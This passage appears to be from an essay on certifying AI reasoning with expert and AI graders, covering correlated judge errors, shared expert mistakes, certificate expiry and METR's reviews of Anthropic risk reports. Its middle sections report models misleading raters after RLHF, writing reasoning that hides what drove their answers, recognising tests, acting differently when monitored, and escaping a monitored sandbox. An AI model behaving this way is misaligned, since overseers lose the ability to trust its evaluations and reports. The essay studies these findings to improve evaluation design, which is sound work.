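*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how independent AI raters are of one another, using nine models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judgement as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people.

The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391. Dividing the number of judges by the design effect gives the number of independent judges with the same error variance:

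Effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The first five judges provided 1.96 effective votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Larger panels seem to be limited too, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* estimates that 32 AI models provide about two effective votes on the same kinds of task.

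Some of the correlation may come from ambiguous sentences, on which a model can differ from the majority without being clearly wrong. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges provided only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same material. That estimate simulates people by drawing from the pooled human answers, so it can't include any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes.

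Better AI models' errors aren't necessarily more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked AI models which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.41 independent votes. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six (these three and three Gemini models) raised its worth from 1.88 to 3.83 independent votes, and its majority vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the majority vote of the first three models alone was more accurate, at 93.3%.

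Repeated votes from one model add even less evidence. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between the errors in such votes. Organisers who count every vote as separate evidence will overstate their certainty. In one set of comparisons from Hossain and colleagues, treating ten judges' votes on 100 items as 1,000 independent observations produced a statistically significant result 79% of the time, compared with 52% when counting each item once.

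### Mistakes shared with the graded AI model

More worryingly, AI graders may make the same mistakes as the model they grade. If both have learned a false rule about drug doses, the grader will give full marks to reasoning that relies on it. None of the studies above measured this directly, but it is plausible because models from different companies share errors. GPT-6 Astra has already given full marks to a toy-counting solution that relied on an invented principle.

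How much damage this does depends on how the organisers use the AI grades. Suppose an AI model makes a subtle error in 20% of cases. Experts give those answers a 2 and the rest a 5, for an average of 4.4. The AI graders miss every error and always give a 5. A mixed panel of two experts and seven AI graders would report an average of 4.87, and adding more AI graders would move the average further from 4.4. The correction method would subtract 0.6, the average gap between the AI and expert grades on the cases that both graded, which would bring the average back to 4.4. The AI grades would save no expert time, because they never vary, but they would not distort the average.

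Shared mistakes make AI graders less useful under the correction method and misleading as extra raters. The correction method protects against these mistakes only while the expert grades still apply. If a developer trains the next version of the AI model to score well with the same AI grader, the gap between AI and expert grades may grow, and the organisers will need new expert grades to measure it.

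The saving may also be limited for the strongest AI models. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that no correction method can cut the number of expert grades needed by more than half if the grader is no more capable than the model it grades. A reference solution or marking scheme could make a grader more accurate than the model it grades, as it did for o3 on mathematical proofs, but an expert usually has to write it.

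AI graders help least in certifying that serious errors are rare. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the correction to pass-or-fail grades. Suppose 1% of answers contain a serious error, and an AI grader flags 80% of those along with 5% of sound answers. Only 14% of the answers it flags would contain a serious error. Its grades would have a correlation of about 0.32 with the truth, so even unlimited AI grades would reduce the number of cases experts have to grade by only 10%.

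Experts could instead check every answer the AI grader flags and a random sample of the rest. This finds errors efficiently but does little to show that few remain. If experts find no errors in 299 unflagged answers, the error rate among unflagged answers could still be as high as 1%, the same limit that 299 error-free answers give without an AI grader. A lower limit would require a trustworthy estimate of how many errors the grader misses. Planted errors could provide one, but only if the grader is as likely to flag them as it is to flag the AI model's real errors.

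## What can a large and precise study still get wrong?

Adding raters and cases reduces only the errors that differ from one rater or case to the next. An error that every grade shares stays in the average, and it can do more harm in a larger study. Suppose an AI model's true average is 3.9, below the pass mark of 4.0, but all the experts overrate its reasoning by 0.3 because they share a mistaken belief. Its measured average will then typically be around 4.2. The study with 20 raters and 220 cases has a standard error of 0.10, so the model needs a measured average of about 4.16 to pass and has a 64% chance of doing so. With four times as many raters and cases, the standard error halves, the required average falls to about 4.08, and the model's chance of passing rises to 99%.

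### Errors that experts share

In the 1980s, many cardiologists gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to patients who had survived a heart attack. Extra beats after a heart attack predict sudden death, and the drugs reduced the extra beats, so the reasoning looked sound. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested it, 63 of the 755 patients who took encainide or flecainide died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

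A panel of cardiologists in 1985 would probably have given high marks to an AI model that recommended these drugs for these reasons. The cardiologists would have agreed closely with one another, and so would a panel ten times the size.

Persuasive writing can also mislead a whole panel. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained AI models with a common method that rewards answers people are likely to approve. People given a few minutes to judge each answer to a reading or programming question accepted more of the models' answers after this training, although the models had not become more accurate. Experts with 20 minutes per answer should be harder to fool, but the clinicians in the study by Recchia and colleagues took even longer and still missed many wrong answers.

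To look for shared errors, organisers can include cases whose outcome is already on record, such as patients with a confirmed final diagnosis, and hide the outcome from the raters. One highly graded argument for a wrong diagnosis proves little, since a doctor can reason well from the available evidence and still be wrong. It is more worrying if raters keep giving high grades to one kind of argument that leads to wrong diagnoses. This check would have missed the cardiologists' mistake, because a patient's death after a heart attack doesn't reveal whether the drug caused it. It took a randomised trial to find that out. AI graders offer little protection against shared errors, because their errors overlap too.

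### Does the written reasoning explain the answer?

A panel can be right that an argument is sound and still be wrong about how the AI model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint led a model to switch to the suggested answer, its written reasoning usually didn't mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old now, so current rates may be quite different.

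In newer, related tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much AI models can work out without writing anything down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes. When AISI told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.

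These tests of ability show that a model could do much of its reasoning where raters can't see it. They don't measure how often it does so in ordinary use, and AISI gives no figures for that. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), states in its abstract that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI models are weakening, some faster than expected.

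Training may make this worse. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, the company exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good to a grader could learn to write better-looking reasoning without changing how it reaches its answers.

Written reasoning is still useful evidence. AI systems that hacked other companies in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in their reasoning traces and logs, as Rein (2026) notes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*. Rein thinks current AI systems are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, but recommends treating everything these systems write as untrusted.

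A high grade shows that the text is a sound argument for the answer. That is enough for a doctor who reads the argument and decides whether to act on it, because the argument is equally sound however the AI model reached the answer. The average grade also remains correct if the cases are a fair sample of real use. But the grades may not be a reliable way to predict how the model will do on other kinds of case.

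In the example of the man with anaemia, suppose most of the test records mention a booking at a bowel clinic, and the AI model bases its recommendation on the booking but writes about the low iron. Experts would give the reasoning a 5. But a patient seeing a general practitioner for the first time has no booking, so the model might recommend only iron tablets.

Organisers could delete the booking from 50 records and compare the new recommendations with the old ones. If 15 change, the booking seems to have mattered in 30% of cases. Some recommendations change by chance, so the organisers should also rerun the original records. If 3 of those 50 change, the booking's effect is closer to 24%. This test can only detect the influence of information that somebody thought to delete.

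### Test cases and real use

Cases written for a study are often tidier than real ones. Suppose 30% of real requests leave out an important test result, and the AI model averages 3.4 on those and 4.4 on the rest, so its average in real use is 4.10. If every case in the study is complete, the study's average will be about 4.40. Adding another thousand complete cases will make that estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to 4.10.

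AI models may also notice that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Alignment evaluations check whether a model will misbehave, often using contrived temptations, so an ordinary diabetes case would probably arouse less suspicion. A model that suspects a test may not act on the suspicion, but 凤凰网 reports that AISI found models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether someone is monitoring them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own assessment that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

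The most likely problem in certifying reasoning is that a model may reason more carefully when the prompt looks like a test. The best check is to mix the test answers with answers the model has already given to real users, and have raters grade them without knowing which are which. If the same raters grade 100 answers of each kind once, the variances from the running example give a standard error of about 0.15 for the difference between the two kinds, which is enough to detect a gap of about 0.37 with 80% power. Detecting a gap of 0.15 would take about 600 answers of each kind.

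If the model does better in the test than in real use, the cause could be the cases or the setting. Organisers can find out which by giving the model the same real requests in the test setting. If its answers are better the second time, something about the setting caused the gap. If they are equally good, the original test cases were probably too easy.

### When a certificate expires

A certificate covers the version of the AI model that the raters graded, with the prompt, tools and safeguards it had at the time. The prompt alone can matter a great deal, as it did in Anand's chatbot study.

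AISI's tests show how much a figure can depend on the setting. Models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor watched them. According to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so the figures for the released product could be very different.

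An update that could change the model's reasoning in general, such as a new underlying model or a rewritten prompt, needs a new study. For a smaller change, a linking study may be enough. Raters grade the old and new versions' answers to the same cases, unlabelled and in random order, and the organisers add the difference in average grade to the old average. The raters should regrade the old answers even if grades already exist, because their standards may have changed.

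Suppose the certified average has a standard error of 0.10, and ten new raters each grade both versions' answers to four new cases. That takes 80 grades, compared with 220 for a new study:

| How much the versions differ | Standard error of the difference | Standard error of the new version's average |
|---|---|---|
| As much as the two AI models in the earlier comparison | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| A quarter of those variances | 0.09 | 0.14 |

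In the first row, the new version would need an estimated average of about 4.35 to pass, so a new study would usually be better. In the second row, it would need 4.22, which is reasonable if the old version was well above the pass mark.

Errors build up if each update is linked only to the one before. After three small updates, the standard error would be 0.19. Linking the third update directly to the certified version would keep the error at 0.14, provided the two are still similar. Organisers should therefore keep the certified version's answers.

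Linking works much less well for a claim that serious errors are rare. If raters who catch every serious error find none in the new version's 40 answers, its error rate could still be as high as 7%. The 299 clean cases that supported the old certificate provide no evidence about errors that the update introduced. Unless there is a strong reason to think the update couldn't affect serious errors, the organisers need another 299 cases.

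A certificate can also go out of date even if the model is never updated, because the field changes. Some reasoning that cardiologists approved of in 1985 was considered dangerous by 1990. It makes sense to give every certificate an expiry date, and to withdraw it earlier if new evidence overturns something the raters relied on.

AI companies face the same question with their safety assessments. In 2025, Anthropic argued that its assessment of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope, according to *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Between its first and second reports of 2026, the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings (the risk that models act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", according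 to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### METR's review of a safety claim

Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed that second report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. It argued, among other things, that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment was unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if it had.

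The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their verdict may not hold for the next model, which may be capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A calculation with invented numbers shows why this criticism is serious. Suppose the chance that the risk is low is 50% before anyone reads the report. If the methods give a "low" rating 90% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high, a "low" rating raises that chance only to 56%. If they gave a "low" rating only 10% of the time when the risk was high, that rating would raise the chance to 90%.

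More reviewers would not have helped much. The three reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so 30 reviewers would have lacked the same missing information. People outside the company had even less information, and some of the examples withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions.

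Access to more data doesn't necessarily settle the matter either. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

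Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to such arrangements in general. She argues that methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI aren't settled, and that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on judgements they can't inspect.

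The reply is that decisions can't wait for perfect evidence, and that weak evidence with stated limits is better than none. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low, even though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It relied partly on the fact that the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This evidence is also imperfect, because nobody knows how many incidents would have come to light, but ignoring it would have been odd.

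I find the reply convincing where the stated limits change what people do.

A hospital that suspects a shared error of up to 0.3 in the experts' grades can require a measured average of 4.46 instead of 4.16, or use the AI model only where a doctor checks each argument. A developer whose safety case depends on a model's limited capabilities can commit to a new assessment before it releases a more capable model. If the hospital or the developer would have made the same decision without the caveats, they are relying on the certificate more than the evidence supports.
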